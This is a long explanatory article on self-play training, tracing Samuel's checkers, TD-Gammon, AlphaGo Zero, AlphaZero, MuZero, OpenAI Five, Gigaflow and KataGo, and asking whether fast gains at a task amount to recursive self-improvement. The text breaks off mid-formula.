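# Self-play and copy-based training as routes to rapid capability gain in AI agents

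## What is self-play, and why might it make AI systems improve quickly?

In self-play, an AI system trains with current or earlier copies of itself as its opponents, partners or task-setters. Researchers have used it since the 1950s, mostly for board games, and it has produced several programs that play better than any human. Some of those programs reached that level within days, starting from random moves. Because of this speed, people also cite self-play in arguments about AI in general, reasoning that if a system can improve so quickly at Go by practising against itself, a system that does AI research might improve quickly too.

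In self-play for a game like checkers, one program plays both sides. It chooses moves using a policy, a rule that takes in the current position and outputs an action. Today the policy is usually a neural network. It may start out random, but one side will still often win, and the result supplies a reward, such as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The training procedure then adjusts the policy to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely, and the adjusted policy plays itself again. The opponent is now stronger too, so some moves that used to win no longer do, and the policy has to find better ones.

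Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that led to reward become more likely. Self-play is the special case in which the agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself, as *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it. For example, OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). People use the term loosely outside two-player games. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that combine neural networks with look-ahead search, found that many authors claim to use self-play on single-player problems in which no version of the agent interacts with another.

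The checkers example relies on a verifier, which is whatever decides whether an answer is right or who has won. In a board game, the rules do this instantly and without error. A proof checker can do it for mathematics, and a set of tests can do it less perfectly for software. Only a person or another model can judge an essay. The example also requires compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP).

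People usually measure how much stronger a new version is with Elo, a rating scale from chess. A player with a lead of D points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, so a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A version that beats its predecessor in three games out of four is rated about 190 points higher, and ten such steps would compound to make the final version a favorite over the first by about 59,000 to one. This calculation assumes that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, which holds for some games but not for rock-paper-scissors.

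### Samuel's checkers and Tesauro's backgammon

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes the first well-known program that learned partly from games against itself. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had it look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a weighted sum of measures such as mobility and control of the centre. It used 16 of these measures at a time, out of 38 that Samuel had written himself.

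For self-play he split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept one scoring formula for the whole game, while Alpha changed its formula after each move. Alpha compared its score for an earlier position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one, then adjusted the weights to shrink the gap. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula, so Alpha next faced an opponent as good as itself. After Alpha had lost three games, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to move it away from a formula that looked good only compared with similar ones.

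Alpha won 16 of its first 28 games and lost 12. It played extremely poorly in the first seven, but by the last seven it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Samuel's main claim was that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who programmed it. This is a fair claim of rapid improvement, though Samuel was not a checkers master.

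Samuel also tried storing positions in memory. The program saved about 53,000 positions with their scores, taken from published games and from its own games against itself and against people, including several masters. This version played openings well, but its middle game hardly improved, and Samuel estimated that improving it would take at least 20 times as many positions. His sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported a much stronger program with a better method of learning from book games, but it still could not outplay the masters.

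Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, went a good deal further. It was a neural network for backgammon that chose the moves for both sides, starting from random weights. As Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, the network looked at each position and estimated the chances of each outcome. After every move a fixed rule changed its weights:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

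Here w stands for the weights, Y for the network's estimate and t for the move number. The bracket is the difference between two successive estimates. The later estimate is made nearer the end of the game and should be a little more reliable, so the rule moves the earlier one towards it. The number α sets the size of this adjustment, and λ sets how far back in the game it reaches. At the end, the actual result replaces the later estimate. In this way, the network can learn something from a single win or loss about moves made fifty turns earlier.

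Tesauro had not expected much from the random start. Two random players could take thousands of moves to finish a game that people finish in 50 or 60. But within a few thousand games the network had learned to hit exposed pieces and to avoid exposing its own, and it learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands. The best network that saw only the raw board trained on 200,000 games and reached strong intermediate play, about the level of Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games and used features he had designed by hand.

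Near-champion play also required those features. With them added, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three top players. Version 2.1, which had more training and a short look-ahead search, lost by a single point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Forty games is a small sample for a dice game, but Robertie also estimated that the program was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. TD-Gammon changed how people play as well. For certain opening rolls, experts had favoured one move for thirty years. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, which imitating the experts would not have revealed, and within a few years tournament players had switched to it.

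Tesauro partly credited the dice, which led games into varied positions and made sure that even random play came to an end. He warned that in a game without chance, a program training on itself might see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself.

### What a copy can be for

In all these programs, the copy is an opponent. A copy can also fill at least three other roles, which have different requirements.

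One copy of an AI system can set problems for another to solve, earning a reward when the problems are hard but solvable. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) mentions an early method of this kind, which generated a curriculum for an agent that had no opponent. Language models can now write problems for copies of themselves, but there are no game rules to settle the result, so a person or another system has to check the answers.

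Copies of an agent can work together toward one goal and, in Zhang and colleagues' formal treatment, can share one reward function. Any gain has to come from dividing the work or catching each other's mistakes. Unlike in a two-player game, the task does not automatically get harder as the copies improve.

A copy can also be a successor. The system changes itself or its own code, and the changed version replaces it if it does better on some test. Samuel's Beta was a successor in a small way, since it inherited Alpha's formula when Alpha won. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version, a loop that runs without continuous human supervision and in which each round builds on the results of earlier ones. The paper's definition allows outside parts such as verifiers and teacher models, so "self" here means that the loop is automatic,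 though it may still depend on many things the model did not make.

### The argument for rapid gain

The case that self-play should produce fast improvement rests on five premises:

1. The opponent is always well matched.
2. Experience costs only compute.
3. Copies can run in parallel.
4. What one copy learns can pass to all of them.
5. The loop needs no human data.

If all five conditions hold, skill at the task should rise about as fast as the available compute allows, because the system doesn't have to wait for teachers, outside opponents or new text to learn from.

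Bansal and colleagues argue that self-play gives agents opponents of roughly the right difficulty at every stage, because beginners face beginners and experts face experts. They trained simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies in contests such as sumo wrestling, where the winner got +1000 and the loser −1000. The agents learned to duck and tackle, although they weren't rewarded specifically for either. OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play* contrasts this with tasks designed by hand, where an agent's behaviour can become only as complex as the problems that people think to pose. However, when Bansal and colleagues always used the most recent opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered, so they drew opponents at random from older versions instead.

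A backgammon program can gain experience using only compute because a computer can simulate the whole game. Tesauro pointed out that this gives a potentially unlimited supply of practice, whereas a program for trading on financial markets might have only a fixed amount of history to learn from. A robot can practice only as fast as its motors move. The premise that experience requires only compute therefore depends on the task, and it is weakest for tasks that people cannot simulate well.

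Running copies in parallel helps more when they share what they learn. For each update, Bansal and colleagues collected 409,600 samples from games running side by side and trained one policy on the whole batch. A chess player who studies an opening for a year cannot pass the result to a thousand colleagues overnight, but anyone can copy a network's weights as easily as any other file.

The claim that self-play needs no human data is the one people most often overstate. OpenAI Five trained without any recordings of human play, and so did AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that became the standard example of fast self-play. But people put knowledge into self-play systems in other ways. Samuel wrote the list of measures, and Tesauro added his features. Bansal and colleagues had to reward their agents for standing and walking during the first 10 to 15% of training, because a humanoid that cannot stand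 up will almost never win a wrestling match by accident, and without wins it has nothing to learn from.

### Getting better, and getting better at improving

Suppose that the five premises hold for some task. What follows is a system that becomes very good at the task, quickly. It does not follow that the system becomes any better at becoming better, and the arguments about AI in general need this second thing. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an improved AI system is also better at making the next improvement. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and forecasters disagree mainly about how long it would last. To get from rapid gain at a task to recursive self-improvement, the argument needs a sixth premise:

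6. The learning process itself improves as the system does.

TD-Gammon does not meet this condition, because self-play improved its backgammon but not its learning rule. After 200,000 games the network played far better, but the same equation still changed its weights, and Tesauro still set α and λ. Its learning improved only in the weak sense that better play produced more instructive games. Tesauro's article ends with good ideas for improving the learner, such as lowering λ during training or mixing in games against experts. A human researcher would have had to carry them out, since the network's skill at backgammon gave it no way to think of them.

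Samuel's work shows the same division of labour, with self-play improving Alpha's checkers while Samuel improved the training procedure. The first 28 games went erratically, so he stopped and made four main changes, including introducing new measures a quarter as often and having Beta copy Alpha only after Alpha had won a majority of games. In the next 28 games, Alpha lost four and drew six, compared with 12 losses in the first series. Samuel warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had kept Beta from copying Alpha for some of the second one.

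A system whose task is AI research is a different case, because as it gets better at its task, it also gets better at improving AI systems. Whether this recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition, and ABC News reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that leading companies use the term differently. Some count any feedback from AI into making better models, while others mean AI that does the whole job on its own. The computer scientist John Thickstun told ABC News that the looser kind has gone on for years, since people already use each generation of models to write code for the next. No company had shown the stricter kind by September 2026, when Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision.

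Even if the sixth premise is true of an AI researcher, its improvement could still be slow. Samuel expected that as learning went on it would become "harder and harder for Alpha to improve its game", and the same may well be true of research. The pace depends on whether each successor speeds up the work by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Suppose a system keeps improving itself, and the first round takes a year. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds together fit into two years, however many there are, at least until a limit such as the time needed to train a model stops the rounds from getting shorter. If each later round instead takes 50% longer than the one before, the fifth round alone takes about five years.

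## How did AlphaGo Zero get from random moves to superhuman Go in three days?

AlphaGo Zero improved quickly because it trained its neural network on the results of its own search. At every turn of every practice game, it searched ahead and usually found a stronger move than the network's first choice. Training then made the network more likely to choose that move without searching. The next search used the improved network, so it found even better moves.

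In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Before AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had built three strong versions of its AlphaGo program. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. All three learned from records of human games as well as from self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and trained without human games.

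### The network and the search

The network takes in the current position and the seven before it and produces two outputs. One is p, a list of probabilities for playing at each of the 361 points of the board and for passing. The other is v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result, where +1 means a certain win for the player to move. The weights start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

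Tree search means looking ahead through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 short simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. For each move a in each position s, the search keeps three numbers: P, the network's probability for the move; N, the number of simulations that have gone through it; and Q, the average value of the positions that those simulations reached. Each simulation goes like this:

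1. Start at the current position and keep taking the move with the highest score, until you reach a position that the network has not yet evaluated.
2. Run the network on that position to get its move probabilities and its value v.
3. Go back along the path, adding 1 to N for every move on it and updating each Q with the new value.

The score in step 1 is

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

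Q is high for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is high for moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried, and the constant c_puct sets how much this counts. Good moves end up with most of the simulations, so the visit counts show which moves the search favours. AlphaGo Zero turns them into a new set of probabilities, π:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

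With τ = 1, a move that got 80% of the visits has an 80% chance of being played. As τ approaches zero, the program always plays the most visited move.

### A small search by hand

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that A is a mistake, and that simulations through A always return −0.2, those through B +0.4 and those through C 0. (In a real search these values would change as it went deeper.) In this example c_puct is 1, and Q is 0 for any move the search hasn't tried yet. At the start every N is zero, so all the scores are zero, and the search breaks the tie by choosing A, the move with the highest probability.

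| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.17 | B |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.22 | B |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.24 | A |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.26 | B |
| 9 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.28 | B |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.30 | B |

In the seventh simulation, for example, A has one visit out of six, so its score is −0.2 + 0.6 × √6 / 2, or about 0.53. That is just high enough for A to be tried again, and the result is again bad. After ten simulations, B has eight visits, A has two and C has none, as C would get its first visit only at the 24th. So π is 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C, which reverses the network's original ranking of A above B.

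### Why the loop climbs

In training, the search picks the moves for both sides until the game ends and the rules settle who won. For every position the program then stores π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss:

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

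The term (z − v)² is large when the network's estimate of the result is wrong. The term with π and p is large when the network gives low probability to moves that the search visited often. The last term keeps the weights small so that the network does not memorise its training games.

In the example above, the middle term starts at −0.2 ln 0.6 − 0.8 ln 0.3, or about 1.07. If training changes the network's probabilities to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the term falls to about 0.74. The next search of a similar position will try B first, leaving more simulations for looking further ahead. Training a network to immediately produce the answer a slower process reached is called distillation. AlphaGo Zero repeatedly distilled its own search, and each new network made the next search stronger.

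The loop also needs a training signal from outside the network, or the network would learn only from its own guesses. The rules of Go provide this signal by determining z, the result of each game. Early in training, v, the network's prediction of that result, is noise, and a search that relies on it is not much better than random play. Results are easiest to predict near the end of a game, so v probably becomes accurate there first. A search from a slightly earlier position can then reach positions where v is accurate, and this accuracy can spread back towards the opening. Tesauro's backgammon rule worked similarly, but without a search to improve the moves during training.

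Silver and colleagues added their own randomness to the practice games to avoid the narrow range of positions that Tesauro had warned about. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose each move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it. The search also mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's probabilities for the current position, so that it would sometimes consider moves the network had rated as unlikely.

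After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. Samuel's checkers program had a cruder version of this test. Each round of self-play consisted of 25,000 games, so the 4.9 million games of the three-day run amount to nearly 200 rounds, or one about every 22 minutes. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round made the program only a little stronger. The program improved quickly because it completed so many rounds in three days.

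After the longest training run, search added more than 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating. It was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the same network played its most probable move without searching. Even the lower rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which did search, so by then the network had learned a great deal from earlier searches.

### Three days, then forty

AlphaGo Zero progressed in stages from beginner's mistakes to strong play over the three days. After 3 hours it was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed a basic grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. At 36 hours it surpassed AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. Human beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training. It also found several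 corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that professionals hadn't known.

After 72 hours of training, DeepMind matched AlphaGo Zero against the exact version of AlphaGo Lee that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same two hours of thinking time per player. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 on much less hardware.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from an online Go server. This network was better at first, but the self-play version beat it within 24 hours. The human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves, getting 54.3% right on a set of professional games, against 49.0% for the self-play network. The self-play network was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (These figures are from the manuscript's table; its main text states the reverse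 about predicting winners.) The self-play network played better despite predicting human moves less well, which is some evidence that it had found a different way to play.

The comparison with the human-trained network is weaker evidence that human data does lasting harm, because that network learned from a fixed set of games and never trained through self-play. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, since it used nearly the same algorithm but started from human games. DeepMind trained a second AlphaGo Zero from scratch for 40 days, with a network twice as deep. It overtook Master during its 29 million games of self-play, and the final version beat Master 89–11. But Master also used some hand-written features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

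The 40-day run reached Master's level at about 21 days. That and the ratings from DeepMind's tournament are enough to roughly sketch the Elo curve. The rating at three days is inferred from the 100–0 score, because with a lead of less than 600 Elo points, AlphaGo Zero would have had less than a 5% chance of winning every game.

| Training time | Level reached | Elo | Average gain per day since the row above |
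|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | |
| 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | about 4,340 or more | 400 or more |
| 21 days | AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | about 30 or less |
| 40 days | final version | 5,185 | about 17 |

The daily gains are only approximate, because the table joins two runs and the programs did not have the same thinking time in every comparison, but progress clearly slowed. Most of the climb from random play to 5,185 came in the first few days. The last 19 days added 327 points, which gives the later version odds of between six and seven to one against the earlier one. Part of the slowdown comes from the larger network, which played about 0.7 million games a day, compared with 1.6 million for the smaller one. DeepMind's schedule also cut the size of the training adjustments a hundredfold over each run. Silver and colleagues didn't test how much each factor mattered,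 or whether the program was nearing the limits of its network or of the game.

Elo ratings based only on games between versions of one program also tend to be too high. To correct for this, DeepMind included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the tournament ratings.

### AlphaZero: one recipe for three games

Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero kept the two-output network, the search, the loss and the random start. It dropped several things that had been specific to Go or specially tuned:

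- AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its meaning, which gave it eight training examples for every position. Chess has no such symmetry, so AlphaZero did without it.
- AlphaZero had no 55% test. A single network changed continually, and the newest version always played the practice games.
- AlphaZero used the same search settings for all three games, apart from the amount of random noise, which depended on how many legal moves a game typically has.
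- It estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in a draw.

Each game still needed its own network and its own training run. AlphaZero passed the champion chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training, the champion shogi program Elmo after less than 2 hours, and AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours. After full training runs of 9 to 34 hours, it played a 100-game match in each of chess, shogi and Go. It beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40. These training times depended on thousands of specialised chips and changed with the set-up. For the version published in *Science* in December 2018, Go training took 13 days, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s AlphaZero AI is the new champion in chess, shogi, and Go* (2018).

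AlphaZero's first chess match was not entirely fair to Stockfish. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that the program had too little memory and that a fixed minute per move made its time management useless. DeepMind then ran a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to those of computer chess tournaments, and AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The margin was smaller, but a method designed for Go had still learned to beat a program that people had refined by hand for years.

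AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. It could win with so few because its network focused the search on the most promising moves.

### MuZero: learning the rules

AlphaZero's search still needed the rules of the game to work out what position would follow from each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Their program, MuZero, searches using only the predictions of a learned model, which has three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network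 does.

During training, MuZero predicts five moves ahead, and the loss compares its predictions with the actual rewards, the move probabilities from later searches and the eventual results. The hidden state can leave out anything about the board that doesn't help with these predictions, so it doesn't have to look like a Go board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. It also played 57 Atari video games and beat the previous best program in 42 of them. Most of these games have no opponent, so MuZero didn't learn them through self-play in the strict sense. It still used search to improve its policy, as it had in the board games.

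Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the role of search in training on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*. When they replaced MuZero's training method with one that learned without search, the program learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. They also varied the number of simulations per move during training. Even six simulations, fewer than the number of possible actions, were enough for rapid improvement, and more simulations gave much better results.

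After training, extra search improved MuZero's play a lot in Go but only slightly in Atari, where the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. This may be because MuZero's predictions were less accurate for Atari, so looking further ahead added errors along with information. This limits the method, because search can correct the network only to the extent that those predictions are accurate.

MuZero still depended on the rules of the game. Its search no longer used them, but a program with the rules built in had to run every practice game and report the winner. This first version also assumed that each move had only one possible outcome, which excluded games with dice. A later variant removed that assumption and could play backgammon.

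### What people had already decided

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero had from the start: the rules, a scoring system, and the board's grid shape and symmetries. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the program might also contain implicit knowledge from its designers' experience building machines for problems like Go. Nearly the same design worked for other games in AlphaZero and MuZero, which partly answers his objection. But he is right that the design itself came from people, and it mattered a great deal.

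AlphaGo Zero's strength also depended on design choices made by people. In one experiment in the AlphaGo Zero paper, the researchers trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's network design with a newer one, a residual network, added more than 600 Elo points. Using a single network to both suggest moves and evaluate positions, instead of a separate network for each, added around 600 more. Together the two changes added about 1,200 points, slightly more than the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. AlphaGo Zero could not have made either change by playing more Go, because its training could change only the network's weights.

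The loss, the training schedule and the goal of winning also stayed as people had set them. The run is therefore a very good example of the first five premises listed earlier, but it doesn't meet the sixth, that the learning process itself improves. The search settings come closest to an exception. An automatic procedure chose them using a network from a preliminary run, and DeepMind repeated this before the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. So the network from one run did improve the learning process of the next in a small way. But the procedure could adjust only a few numbers in a search that people had designed, and AlphaZero later did well in three games without tuning those numbers for each game.

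## How much of the speed comes from cheap simulation and large compute budgets?

AlphaGo Zero trained for three calendar days, but its practice games would have taken about 13 years on a single machine. A person playing eight one-hour games every day would have needed nearly 1,700 years to play as many. DeepMind fitted them into three days because simulating Go takes very little computation and because Google had thousands of chips to run the games in parallel.

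### What three days of Go cost

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in 72 hours, or about 19 per second. DeepMind did not publish how many machines played them, but *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post by an outsider, estimates the number. At 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, one machine needs 84 seconds per game and would finish about 3,000 games in three days, so about 1,595 machines must have run in parallel. Each had four tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks, for a total of 6,380 TPUs.

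| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Practice games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Games per second | 19 | 8 |
| Time one four-TPU machine would need | 13 years | 155 years |
| Time a person would need at eight games a day | 1,700 years | 9,900 years |
| Rental price of the TPUs in 2018 | about $3 million | about $35 million |

The 40-day column assumes that the larger network took twice as long per move. The prices are what an outsider would have paid Google. DeepMind probably paid less, but it would also have paid for salaries and failed experiments.

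In its matches, AlphaGo Zero ran on just one machine with four TPUs, and people have often mistaken this for the training hardware. A press summary from Nature Asia mentioned the single machine right next to the five million practice games. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni even praised DeepMind for training the system on four TPUs. The chips had three separate jobs:

| Program | Playing practice games | Adjusting the network | Playing a match |
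|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | about 6,380 TPUs (outside estimate) | 64 graphics processors, 19 ordinary processors | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaZero | 5,000 TPUs | 64 newer TPUs | 4 TPUs |

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 44 million practice games of chess in nine hours, about 1,360 per second. It passed Stockfish after four hours, but that training used 20,000 TPU-hours, which would have taken a single chip more than two years.

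These were also some of the largest training runs of their time in any part of AI. According to *Tracking large scale AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. Epoch puts AlphaGo Zero at about 3 × 10²³. The next model on a similar scale, a Google chatbot called Meena, did not appear until 2020. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports a 300,000-fold rise in training compute between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. Because the sudden improvement in Go coincided with a large increase in compute, it is poor evidence of how quickly self-play improves a system when compute is held steady.

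### Buying experience in parallel

Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map, takes much more computation to simulate than Go. A match lasts about 45 minutes and takes OpenAI Five around 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in Go. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that OpenAI ran its practice games at half normal speed because the same machines could then run slightly more than twice as many at once. At that speed, a single game running nonstop would have given the program only 12 hours of play per day. OpenAI ran enough games in parallel to give it an average of about 250 years of play for each day of training, and about 45,000 years in total.

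The machines running the matches sent off their latest stretch of play about once a minute, without waiting for a match to end. This kept the time between playing and learning short even though each match was long. The program learned from batches of up to three million decision steps.

OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts. Training used about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for AlphaGo Zero. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games. It played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and people had written rules for some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items.

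During those ten months, OpenAI's engineers also changed the network, the training code or the game version about every two weeks, transferring the learned weights each time to avoid starting again. So it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from self-play alone.

### Gigaflow and the price of a fast simulator

Driving can be far cheaper to simulate than Dota 2. In 2025, researchers at Apple trained a driving policy through self-play in Gigaflow, a simulator they built for speed. One machine with eight graphics processing units (GPUs) produced 42 years of driving experience per hour, or about 1,000 years per day, which is four times OpenAI Five's average. The policy drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres for less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 in total. It beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without learning from any human driving.

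Gigaflow's policy also drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) puts the rate for American drivers at about one police-reported crash per 800,000 km. These figures don't show that the policy is safer than people, because copies of the policy drove the other cars in its test. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that Gigaflow also used only synthetic maps and gave all its vehicles the same dynamics. Copies can learn to coordinate in ways that human drivers wouldn't expect, which *SPACeR* (2025) treats as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads.

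*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to rebuild Gigaflow's approach with other software, with the eventual aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its policies performed worse than Gigaflow's. Because the team had changed the training process and was not trying to match the benchmark scores, the work is neither a failed replication nor independent confirmation of Gigaflow's results.

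Much of Gigaflow's speed comes from what the simulator leaves out. Yin et al. (2026), in *Pictura*, point out that self-play needs so many steps per second that it restricts what a driving agent can observe. Most self-play drivers receive lists of nearby vehicles and lanes, while a real car has to work these out from camera images. OpenAI made the same compromise in Dota 2, giving its program about 16,000 numbers describing the game, partly because drawing every frame would have taken many times more compute.

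Some of the reliance on fast simulation and large compute budgets may be temporary. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses simple camera-like images and a fast simulator called Gigapixel, and it replaces reinforcement learning with an imitation-based method because reinforcement learning would need too many steps to train large policies that learn from images.

### How the cost of Go fell

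DeepMind didn't release AlphaZero's training code, so other groups rebuilt the method. Facebook's version, ELF OpenGo, beat professional players. Volunteers built Leela Zero and trained it over several years on donated GPU time. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo, built by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, then reached the same level with much less compute.

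| Program | Training hardware | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, main Go run | 5,000 TPUs for several days | about 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks | about 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | about 27 GPUs for 19 days | about 1.4 GPU-years |

KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the compute. The two can be compared fairly because they used the same model of GPU. Wu also estimates that KataGo was at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero.

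The biggest inefficiency in the AlphaZero method was that each game gives the network only one result to learn from, so it needs many games. But the searches used to train its move choices must be long enough to improve on its first choice. Running a long search on every move slows the games down, so the network gets fewer results to learn from.

Wu's solution was to search thoroughly on a random quarter of the moves and quickly on the rest. At first, a thorough search ran 600 simulations and a quick one 100, for an average of 225 per move. The same compute therefore produced about 2.7 times as many games as thorough searches on every move would have. Only the thorough searches trained the network to choose moves, so it got about two-thirds as many examples for that, but the extra games more than made up for the loss.

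KataGo was also trained to predict the final score, who would own each point of the board, and the opponent's next move. If it lost a game because it misjudged one corner, the ownership map showed where it went wrong, which the result alone could not. Its network could also combine information from the whole board early on.

KataGo's search also tried some unlikely moves several times in case they were good. Wu removed most of the visits to bad moves from the training data so the network wouldn't learn to play them. Training started with a small, fast network and moved to larger ones as play improved.

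Wu tested the main techniques separately and found that each one contributed. Most could transfer to other games, but some, such as the ownership map and some extra inputs, are specific to Go. As with TD-Gammon, people devised all of these improvements.

People kept using large amounts of compute even as training became more efficient. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts KataGo's original run at 513 GPU-days and its later, stronger networks at over 15,000, about 29 times as much. The compute needed for smaller experiments did fall a lot. *Pgx* (2023) describes game simulators that run on the GPU itself. Its AlphaZero-style training could run on a single GPU, with 1,024 games in parallel and 32 simulations per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800.

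### How much skill does more compute buy?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts how performance changes with compute, model size or some other quantity. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex suits this kind of study because the board can be any size. The compute needed grew exponentially with both the desired strength and the size of the board. Results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well.

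Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, studied AlphaZero on two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. They found that playing strength follows a power law. If two well-sized agents train with compute C₁ and C₂, the odds that the first beats the second are roughly

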